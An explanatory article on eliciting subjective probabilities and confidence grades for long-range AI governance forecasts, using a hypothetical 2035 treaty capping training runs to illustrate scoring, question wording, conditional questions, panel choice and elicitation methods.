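# Eliciting subjective probabilities and rating confidence in long-range forecasts of AI governance

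## What a stated probability and a confidence rating mean

Forecasts of how governments and companies will control artificial intelligence (AI) over the coming decades rest mostly on expert judgement. There are few past cases to count when forecasting whether states will agree a treaty on AI, or whether a country will require AI developers to hold a licence. Forecasters instead ask experts for a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expect an event, given what they know. Experts often add a range or a label such as "low confidence", and readers can easily mistake the probability and the range or label for a single statement about how likely the event is.

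Suppose an expert is asked for the probability that a verified international agreement limiting the largest AI training runs will be in force on 31 December 2035, and answers 15%. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. "Verified" means that the parties can check on each other, for example by inspecting data centres.

### Degree of belief and the price of a bet

The 15% measures the expert's own degree of belief that the agreement will be in force on that date, and two well-informed people may differ. It cannot be a frequency, like the one in six for rolling a four over many throws of a die, because the date will come only once.

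Philosophers usually define a degree of belief in terms of a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition, in which a person's probability for an event is the rate at which she would exchange a guaranteed sum for a prize that depends on the event. A ticket that pays $100 if the agreement is in force on the date, and nothing otherwise, is worth $15 to the expert who answers 15%. She would buy it for less or sell it for more, and at exactly $15 she would be equally willing to do either.

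Nobody needs to place the bet, and for questions like this one it is better if nobody does. An expert who campaigns for the agreement might overstate her price to make the agreement look likelier. Money due in 2035 is also worth less than money today, which lowers the price she would pay however likely she thinks the agreement is. And nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, though a man in the UK placed one before the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds. Later writers therefore define the probability by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not she trades at it. There may still be no single fair price, because an expert might buy the ticket only at $10 or below and sell it only at $25 or above. Some philosophers take such a gap as a sign that one number is the wrong way to represent what she believes.

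The betting picture also shows why her probabilities have to fit together. Suppose she prices the first ticket at $15, and a second ticket, which pays $100 if the agreement is *not* in force, at $75. Her two probabilities sum to 0.90. A trader buys both tickets from her for $90. One of them must pay, so she hands over $100 and loses $10 whatever happens in 2035. (If the two prices had summed to more than $100, the trader would have sold her the tickets instead.) A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, for instance that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if her probabilities are incoherent.

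Few forecasters will ever meet such a trader. The practical worry, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey raised in the 1920s, is that a person with incoherent beliefs will choose differently depending on how the options are presented. Such an expert would give different advice to a ministry that asks "how likely is the agreement?" than to one that asks "how likely is it to fail?"

Probabilities need more than coherence to reflect the world. De Finetti's strict followers ask only that people obey the rules of probability and use them to update on new evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this allows someone to be nearly certain of nonsense.

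### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Part of that tie is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events to which she gives 20% will happen. A single forecast of 15% is neither well nor badly calibrated, so to check the expert's 15%, one would collect all the different events to which she gave about 15% and count how many happened. Even a forecast of a one-off event can therefore be linked to a frequency, though that frequency describes the forecaster's habits of judgement rather than how often treaties are made.

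Good probability forecasts need more than calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another even though the second gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower ones to everything false. The first set lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

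Weather forecasts illustrate both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, listed ten forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that the forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones but were poorly calibrated. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when they gave it less than a 20% chance, and on half of those when they gave it 80% or more.

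The score that now carries Brier's name takes in both properties at once. For one event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 is what a forecaster gets for being certain and wrong. Brier himself added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice this one. In the one-event form, saying 30% on each of the ten occasions averages 0.21, and the forecasters' actual numbers averaged about 0.095. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. For comparison, forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.207, according to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI.

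Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability they did not believe. Suppose the expert believes the probability is 15% but considers publishing 5%, so that she will look decisive if the talks fail, as she expects them to.

| Published probability | Score if the agreement is in force | Score if it is not | Score she should expect, believing 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
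| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1375 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by her own belief. For the honest number, this gives 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275, and the other number is calculated the same way. Shading the forecast makes her expected score worse, and this holds for any probability she might believe. If she believes q and publishes p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

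Squaring the difference between p and o gives forecasters a reason to publish the probability they believe. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, someone who believes 15% would expect a score of 0.255 from publishing 15% and only 0.15 from publishing 0%, so they would do best to publish 0% for every unlikely event.

The score on a single long-range question, such as one about a treaty in 2035, will not show who forecast honestly. The expert who publishes 5% scores better than an honest forecast of 15% whenever the agreement is not in force, which she thinks is 85% likely. She gains only 0.02 in that case and loses 0.18 if the agreement is in force, but it takes many resolved questions for that difference to show.

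### The probability, the range and the confidence grade

In everyday speech, "I'm 80% confident" states a probability, but "high confidence" in intelligence reports and climate assessments usually means something else, which causes confusion. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the two for national security analysts. They define probability as the estimated chance that a statement is true, and confidence as the degree to which the analyst believes she has a sound basis for that estimate. "Overconfidence" refers to probability in this sense. When Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), found national security officials overwhelmingly overconfident across more than 60,000 assessments, he meant that they were poorly calibrated because they had been too certain.

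A confidence grade is a label such as low, medium or high that describes the basis of an estimate, not the likelihood of the event. A claim can therefore be judged very likely and still get a low grade. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. He was sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his agency could not find the other parts of such a programme, so he told the president, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush decided against a strike. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the same probability can also have very different bases. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows a level race, or because she has not looked at the race at all.

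A range gives a lower and an upper value around a best estimate. If the estimate is a date or a quantity, the true value will eventually fall inside the range or outside it. A range of 5% to 30% around a probability of 15% is harder to interpret, because no one will observe a true probability in 2035 to compare with it. The forecaster may mean the spread of answers in a panel, the values she thinks a reasonable person could defend, or where she expects her own estimate to be in two years, and she must say which. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. A range of 60% to 95% would have accurately reported the two opinions but hidden the reason for the gap, which came out only when President Obama asked. Morell remembered how circumstantial evidence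 had misled the agency about Iraq's weapons.

"15%, low confidence" and "15%, high confidence" state the same chance, with odds of 17 to 3 against the agreement. The confidence grade should make no difference to a decision that someone must make once and today, at least on the standard theory of expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability regardless of how the forecaster arrived at the number. A low grade is no reason to move the 15% towards zero or towards 50%.

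Two experts who give the same probability can differ in how far they expect new evidence to move it. Suppose both say 15%. The first has little to go on and thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the leading AI powers let inspectors into each other's data centres by 2028, which she considers 50% likely. She will say 25% if they do and 5% if they do not. The second has studied arms control for years, has already allowed for most of what inspections could teach him, and would move only to 16% or 14%. Each expert's possible future answers average 15%, as coherence requires, so today they would accept the same bets. But a government that can wait until 2028 has good reason to do so if it relies on the first expert, and hardly any if it relies on the second.

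This holds only if the grade describes how far an estimate is likely to move, and often it describes something else. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how much the analyst expects new information to change her view. These parts can support different grades for the same forecast. A forecast of war between the United States and China by 2030 rests largely on speculation, which suggests a low grade, but more study is unlikely to change it much in time to be useful. The low grade is therefore not a reason to order another year of research.

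Some evidence suggests that people can use the finer distinctions. The same authors gave 223 officials at the US National War College short scenarios, including a hostage rescue in which the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. The authors separately varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Each of these affected how the officials judged the decision. The scenarios lack the pressures of a real decision, and the authors warn against using the size of the effects to predict what would happen in practice.

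### What forecasts of AI governance ask about

Some recurring questions are about whether states will conclude a treaty and whether it will still bind them years later. Others are about national law, such as a requirement that companies obtain a licence before they train or release a powerful model, or about verification, which is both a technical and a political matter. The hardest questions are conditional, such as the probability of a catastrophe *if* governments adopt a certain policy. If they never adopt it, no outcome will settle the forecast. Yet conditional forecasts are the most useful to decision-makers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that an official can learn little from a bare 20% for some event about whether anything she does would change it.

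Long-range forecasts of AI governance all have few precedents to draw on. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of the event among similar past cases, but Convergence Analysis notes that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no clear set of similar cases. There is slightly more to go on for a treaty on training runs, since states have made arms control agreements before, but the forecaster still has to decide which of them resemble an agreement about computation. Experts also disagree widely about where AI is heading, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In one tournament on existential risks, specialists and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) still disagreed on the questions about AI after months of debate.

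Late resolution makes this worse, because a forecaster whose question resolves in 2035 can't learn from a mistake before then. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, write mostly about when human-level AI will arrive. They warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short-range, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. The warning also applies to governance, where the track record is at least as thin.

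Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Treaties are more exposed to this effect than chips. If a respected panel gives a treaty a 5% chance, diplomats may put their effort elsewhere, and the talks may then fail partly because of the forecast. A forecast of catastrophe could instead frighten governments into an agreement that prevents it. In both cases, we can't cleanly judge from the outcome whether the forecast was a good one when the panel made it.

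One way to get a grip on so remote an event is to list the ways in which it could fail to happen. Each entry on such a list is a failure node, one listed way in which an outcome can fail, with its own probability. The invented agreement has four:

- Governments never negotiate an agreement that limits the largest training runs.
- They negotiate one, but the states that matter do not ratify it, so it never enters into force.
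- It enters into force, but verification fails and the parties cannot tell whether the others are keeping to the limit.
- It works for a time, and then a major power withdraws before the end of 2035.

An expert can now answer in two ways: estimate the probability of the agreement as a whole, or estimate the probabilities of the four failures and work out the probability that remains. Coherence requires the two answers to match.

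## Writing the question and choosing whom to ask

The two answers can match only if the expert has the same event in mind both times. If she thinks of any signed treaty when she gives her direct answer, but of a working inspection regime when she lists the failures, the numbers will differ for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. Whoever runs the forecast therefore has to write resolution criteria, the rules for what would count as a yes, before asking anyone.

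Public statements about AI risk often leave out the period or conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI developer Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction if she thinks governments will probably step in.

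### Rewriting a question about an "effective AI treaty"

If a ministry asks an expert, "Will there be an effective AI treaty?", nobody could show in 2035 that her answer was wrong. To fix this, the forecaster has to specify the event, the threshold, the date, the source used to resolve the question and the policies the answer should assume.

**Event.** "Effective" combines two events, that a treaty exists and that it makes AI safer. People may still dispute the second decades later, and it needs its own question. "AI treaty" is also too broad, because it would cover an agreement on labelling AI-generated images. The ministry cares about limits on computation, so the question becomes "Will an international agreement limiting the largest AI training runs be in force?"

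A forecaster asking whether countries will agree to limit AI training has to specify which countries must take part, what form the limit must take and how much checking is enough. Otherwise, an agreement between two small countries with no large data centres could count. She might require that the United States and China both join, that the agreement set a numerical cap on the computation used in any one training run, and that inspections be completed in both countries. She would leave the size of the cap to the negotiators, because nobody knows what will count as a large training run in 2035.

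Thresholds are worth testing on a few people first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, began with a scale on which a financial loss above $10 billion counted as catastrophic. A pilot showed this was too low, because some risks already cause more than that every year. They raised the figure to $100 billion, which left a gap in the scale, so that a loss of $50 billion was too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

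The question should ask whether an agreement will be in force *on* 31 December 2035, rather than *by* that date, because the ministry wants to know whether the limit will last. An agreement that enters into force in 2030 and collapses in 2034 would count under "by" but not under "on".

**Source of resolution.** Somebody has to decide in early 2036 whether the answer is yes. A public register of treaties can show whether the agreement is in force, but probably not whether the inspections took place. For matters of judgement, the forecaster can appoint a small committee in advance. One question in *Long list of AI questions*, about the share of US patents for designs generated mainly by AI, resolves according to the best estimate of a "resolution council".

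Using a committee to settle a question has its own risk, because people may forecast the committee's judgment instead of events in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be slower, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%.

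**Policies assumed.** The expert needs to know whether to allow for whatever governments are likely to do in the meantime or to imagine that they do nothing new. For the ministry's question, she should allow for everything she expects. The finished question reads:

> Will a verified international agreement limiting the largest AI training runs be in force on 31 December 2035? The parties must include the United States and China, and the agreement must cap the computation used in any one training run. "Verified" means that inspectors carried out the agreement's checks in both countries during 2035. The ministry will appoint three arms control lawyers before the forecast, and they will decide the answer by 31 March 2036. Forecasters should allow for any policies they expect governments to adopt.

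The last test is to invent awkward cases and check whether the question's wording gives a clear answer. If China gives notice in November 2035 that it will leave the following May, the agreement is still in force on the question's date, so the answer is yes. Real events soon produce such cases too. In May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, or close to one, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that it did not count, because the models had already been released.

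A narrow question has a clear answer, but it can miss an event that matters just as much to the person who asked. For example, the ministry's question would still resolve as no if the leading AI companies agreed among themselves to limit training runs. The usual remedy is to ask several narrow questions rather than make one question less precise.

### How wording moves the answers

Even careful wording can shift forecasts by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, part of the AI Impacts survey series. They asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more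 cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others that asked when truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, which may have led respondents to picture particular jobs and the obstacles in each. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

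The answer format also matters. AI Impacts distinguishes a "fixed-years" format, in which people give the probability of a milestone by a stated year, from a "fixed-probabilities" format, in which they give the year by which the milestone reaches a stated probability. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned these formats to respondents from the same population, using the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. The forecasts reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years format and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format.

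Governance forecasts usually use the fixed-years form ("how likely is the agreement by 2035?"). Nobody seems to have checked whether the same effect holds for treaties. If it does, this form will produce lower probabilities than asking for the year in which the agreement becomes 15% likely. A forecaster with enough respondents can give each version to half of them and report both results.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The commentator Hanania gives figures from a survey of that date, in which the median probability of human extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one wording of the question in the 2023 survey produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These medians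 don't establish that researchers had become twice as worried, because the 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways and only answers to identical wordings can be safely compared.

### Two forecasts of catastrophe by 2030

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. In this method, people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute repeats in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

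| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | The top level of harm in any one of ten areas, for example over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy or democratic norms | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Policy assumed | No additional measures against AI risks | None specified |
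| What each figure covers | One of 24 risks | AI as a whole |
| Summary of the answers | Mean | Median |
| Result | Up to 21.5% | 0.3% |

The highest MIT figure, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, is about 70 times the LEAP figure, but the events are very different. Ten per cent of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, which is 800 times the MIT threshold for deaths, and the MIT definition doesn't require any deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which would add up to more than $100 billion over five years at the same rate. An expert who added up such losses and blamed AI for most of them would reach the threshold for losses far sooner than one who pictured a single disaster.

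LEAP's answers give a rough idea of how much the definition matters. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, roughly fifty times the same panel's probability for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

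The definition can therefore explain most of the seventyfold gap, though the comparison is imperfect. The threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than a million, which inflates the 16%, while the MIT definition includes harms to democracy and privacy that LEAP's question leaves out. Each MIT figure also covers only one risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall probability. Adding up the 24 figures would not give it, because the risks overlap and are probably correlated.

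Part of the remaining difference may come from whether the mean or the median is reported. A few very high answers can raise the mean while barely changing the median, and in the 2023 survey of AI researchers the mean for extinction was three times the median. The MIT figures also assume no new safeguards, which raises them, and come from a panel of risk specialists, who may worry more than other experts. Better definitions will not remove every difference. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about AI from the same data.

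People who repeat a forecast also often leave out its definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing "mass harm that could kill millions". A reader would not guess from this that a loss of $100 billion, with no deaths, would meet the forecast's definition.

### Conditional questions

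A conditional question asks for a probability assuming something else happens: "If the United States requires a licence for training the largest AI models by the end of 2028, what is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035?" The condition, like the outcome, needs an event, a threshold and a date. If the condition fails, no outcome can settle the forecast. It is therefore best to ask the same question with the opposite condition as well ("if the United States does *not* require a licence…"), so that one of the two will resolve.

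The two answers and the probability of licensing together fix the unconditional forecast. Suppose an expert thinks licensing 80% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% with it and 10% without it. Her overall probability is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

If she publishes only the 3.6%, an opponent of licensing may say that the risk is too small to justify the burden. But the figure is low largely because she expects licensing, without which she puts the risk at 10%. If a forecaster assumes a policy response without saying so, the forecast cannot serve as an argument against that policy. Readers commenting on Hanania's article made this point about surveys of AI researchers, suggesting that some of the optimists may expect governments to curb the technology. A forecast made on the assumption of no response, however, does not show how much a response would help.

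Comparing the two conditional answers can mislead in its own way. Governments are more likely to adopt licensing when AI looks dangerous, so the news that they have adopted it is partly news about the danger. Suppose that alarming and calm developments are equally likely, and that licensing halves the risk in both cases:

| Developments in AI | Chance of licensing | Catastrophe with licensing | Catastrophe without licensing |
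|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Someone with these views who is asked the plain conditional questions should answer about 9% with licensing and about 4% without it. Licensing halves the risk but appears to double it, because most of the worlds with licensing are ones with alarming developments. To estimate the policy's effect, the forecaster has to hold the developments fixed and ask about each row separately.

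Conditional questions are hard to write well. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate each risk a second time, supposing that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against it. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and that for competition between AI developers from 16.6% to 7%. The researchers kept the description of these efforts short to avoid steering experts towards a particular number. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, so an official cannot tell from the result which policy would reduce the risk.

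LEAP used fuller scenarios about AI itself. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Detail has a drawback here too, because each added sentence is one more thing the forecaster must suppose. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes the objection that even the slow scenario contains a contested claim about household robots.

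### Choosing the panel

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they concede that their panel may be less well calibrated as a result. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly on questions that resolve sooner. Many projects now use both specialists and forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus had professional forecasters work alongside subject experts at a two-day workshop on policies for reducing AI risk.

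For the agreement on training runs, it isn't obvious who the experts are. AI researchers know what a training run involves but may know little about how the US Senate handles treaties. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape the future of AI. A sensible panel would include people who know arms control, American politics, Chinese politics and the inspection of data centres. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In the MIT panel, 79% came from Europe or North America, which would be a serious weakness for a question that depends on what the Chinese government will accept.

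Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts. They advise organisers to invite a group that varies in knowledge, age, experience and gender instead, as a proxy for different ways of thinking.

People who volunteer to forecast AI risk may differ from those who don't. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, the passage of time, and a change in wording, as the organisers had added the idea of "unimpeded" AI development to the question.

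The same worry applies, less strongly, to the MIT study. The team invited 826 experts through channels it could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Each participant rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worried them most. An organiser can limit the problem by drawing up the list of invitees first, publishing the response rate and checking whether those who declined differ visibly from those who took part.

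Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know most about AI often work for companies that regulation would affect. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. Two of the bank's staff also sat on the panel, according to IDM. Two anonymous panellists among 272 can hardly have moved the averages, but two on a panel of eight would matter. Excluding everyone with a stake would lose too much knowledge. The organiser can instead ask panellists to declare their interests, then report the result with and without those who have one. Whoever designs the questions and leads the discussion should have no stake in the decision.

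Organisers can now ask AI models too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models, which was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. LEAP's experts had given 2% for 2050 on a similar question. Models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, but using them does not remove conflicts of interest, because their developers are the companies that an agreement on training runs would bind.

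In simulations and experiments that Hanea and colleagues review, a panel of five to 12 people is enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can swing the result, and beyond 12, each extra person adds very little. One expert is too few. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers accounts for the other half.

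Large surveys are meant to find out what a whole profession thinks. Extra respondents make the average more precise, but they don't bring opinions closer together or make the average more likely to be right. For a question like the ministry's, eight well-chosen people would be enough. In the MIT study, 79% of the experts stayed for all three rounds. At that rate, an organiser who wants eight at the end should start with ten or eleven.

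## Obtaining a probability or a range from one expert

Each member of the ministry's panel should answer alone before hearing what the others think. Hanea and colleagues note that all the established procedures require this, so that nobody defers to a dominant colleague. The interview also needs a facilitator who knows how to ask for probabilities.

The facilitator must counter well-documented habits of judgement. People stay too close to the first number they meet (anchoring), judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind (availability), and give ranges that miss the truth more often than they expect (overconfidence). O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains how careful procedure can limit all three. The expert trains, reviews the evidence, gives bounds and then a best estimate, sees what her answers imply, and revises them. The evidence is stronger for some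 of these steps than for others.

### From training to revision

Training usually consists of one or two practice questions in the same format as the real ones, and its clearest benefit is that it exposes misunderstandings. The European Food Safety Authority once emailed its experts detailed written instructions, and O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read the instructions or not understood them. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe a similar problem at the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to forecast losses of an aircraft it had never flown. To test the experts' judgement, the team included questions with known answers, along with links to the sources. Some experts thought the links were background reading and looked the answers up. Others couldn't tell which way round a ratio went, so the team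 switched to plain counts.

Training may also make the numbers more accurate, but this is less certain. *Developing expert political judgment*, a study of forecasters in geopolitical tournaments, reports that a training course improved their judgement but does not establish which parts of the course helped. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study proving that training and feedback help in interviews with experts, apart from some work on undergraduates.

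Next, the expert goes through the evidence for and against the event, which is meant to counter availability. An expert just back from an AI summit will remember the diplomats' promises more vividly than the treaties that were never ratified. O'Hagan recommends giving her a written dossier of all the relevant evidence. For the agreement on training runs, it might list past arms control agreements with inspections, how long each took to negotiate and which great powers later withdrew. The expert reads a draft and adds whatever is missing. O'Hagan bases his case for the dossier on how memory works, and the dossier takes a good deal of time. At a one-day workshop he ran for the UK Department of Health on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in 2035, training, practice and the dossier took up the morning, and the five experts started estimating the quantity itself at 14:15.

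The facilitator asks for numbers only after this, and she should avoid suggesting any herself. O'Hagan showed why with an experiment on about 180 people who attended his courses. He asked them for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales gave their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million did. The half who answered the question about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to *both* questions than those who started with 2 million. The participants were not a random sample of any population, but O'Hagan assigned the order at random, and the pattern held across the ten courses with one exception.

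An expert can also anchor on her own best estimate and, if she gives it first, may build too narrow a range around it. The facilitator therefore asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. O'Hagan argues that the two bounds then pull the estimate in opposite directions, so their effects roughly cancel out. To test a bound, the facilitator asks the expert to imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside it. The bound is wide enough if she would suspect a mistake in the report, but if she would be only a little surprised, she should move it outward.

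The facilitator gives feedback by pointing out something that the expert's answers imply but that she did not say. If she gives the agreement a 15% chance, for example, she implies an 85% chance of no such agreement on that date, which may seem wrong to her. She can then change any of her answers. In the Australian study, eight of the nine experts whose answers the team analysed gave better ranges the second time. The share of their ranges that contained the truth rose by a median of 18 percentage points. However, they had discussed the questions with colleagues in between, so we cannot infer from this gain how reviewing her answers would affect an expert working alone.

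### Four methods for a quantity

Some forecasts are about a quantity rather than a single event. Suppose the ministry also asks how many states will have binding licensing for frontier AI (the most capable models) on 31 December 2035. One number would not show how unsure the expert is, so the facilitator tries to obtain a probability distribution, meaning the probability she gives to each possible count.

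It is better to avoid statistical language when asking an expert for a probability or a range. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reviews experiments in which people looked at samples and estimated their properties. In 1961, the psychologist Shuford projected grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and asked what proportion were red. In that and similar experiments, the average answer was usually within 5% of the truth. People are fairly good at estimating medians, but poor at judging variances and the far ends of a distribution. Dstl acknowledges that an expert on the future has no sample to look at, but expects the same difficulties to apply.

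It describes four methods that rely on the easier judgements. All begin with a plausible range, and the expert gives 0 to 40 states.

In the *bisection* method, the expert repeatedly divides the possibilities into equally likely halves. The facilitator first asks for the median, which the true count is equally likely to be above or below. The expert says 10. She then divides the counts below 10 at 5, so that 0 to 5 is as likely as 5 to 10, and divides the counts above 10 at 18. Each of the four intervals has a probability of 25%. Dstl suggests checking each division by asking whether she would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side. She should also find a count between 5 and 18 as likely as one outside that range.

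Dstl advises facilitators to ask for the "most likely" value rather than explain what a median is. This is simpler, but it gives the wrong number when the distribution is lopsided. An expert may think 6 is the most likely count and still put the median at 10, because the count could rise far above 10 but cannot fall below zero.

In the *tertile* method, she divides the possibilities into three equally likely parts instead of four. She chooses fewer than 7 states, 7 to 14, and 15 or more. The two methods require similar thinking, and O'Hagan's guidance recommends either.

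With *fixed thresholds*, the facilitator names the values and the expert supplies the probabilities. Dstl sets each threshold two-thirds of the way from one end of the plausible range to the median, which here gives about 7 and 20. The expert puts the chance of fewer than 7 states at 35% and the chance of 20 or more at 20%. This method suits a ministry that cares about one particular number, such as one that will seek licensing at home only if 20 other states have it. However, a threshold can act as an anchor, and O'Hagan's census questions were of this type.

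In the *trial roulette* method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about 10 equal bins and gives the expert 10 to 20 chips. The expert places more chips in the bins she thinks are more likely to contain the true value. With 20 chips, each chip represents a 5% probability.

| Method | What the expert decides | Her answers for the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Values that make four equally likely parts | 5, 10 and 18 |
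| Tertiles | Values that make three equally likely parts | 7 and 15 |
| Fixed thresholds | The probability beyond each given value | 35% for fewer than 7, 20% for 20 or more |
| Trial roulette | The number of chips in each bin of four states, from 0–3 to 36–39 | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |

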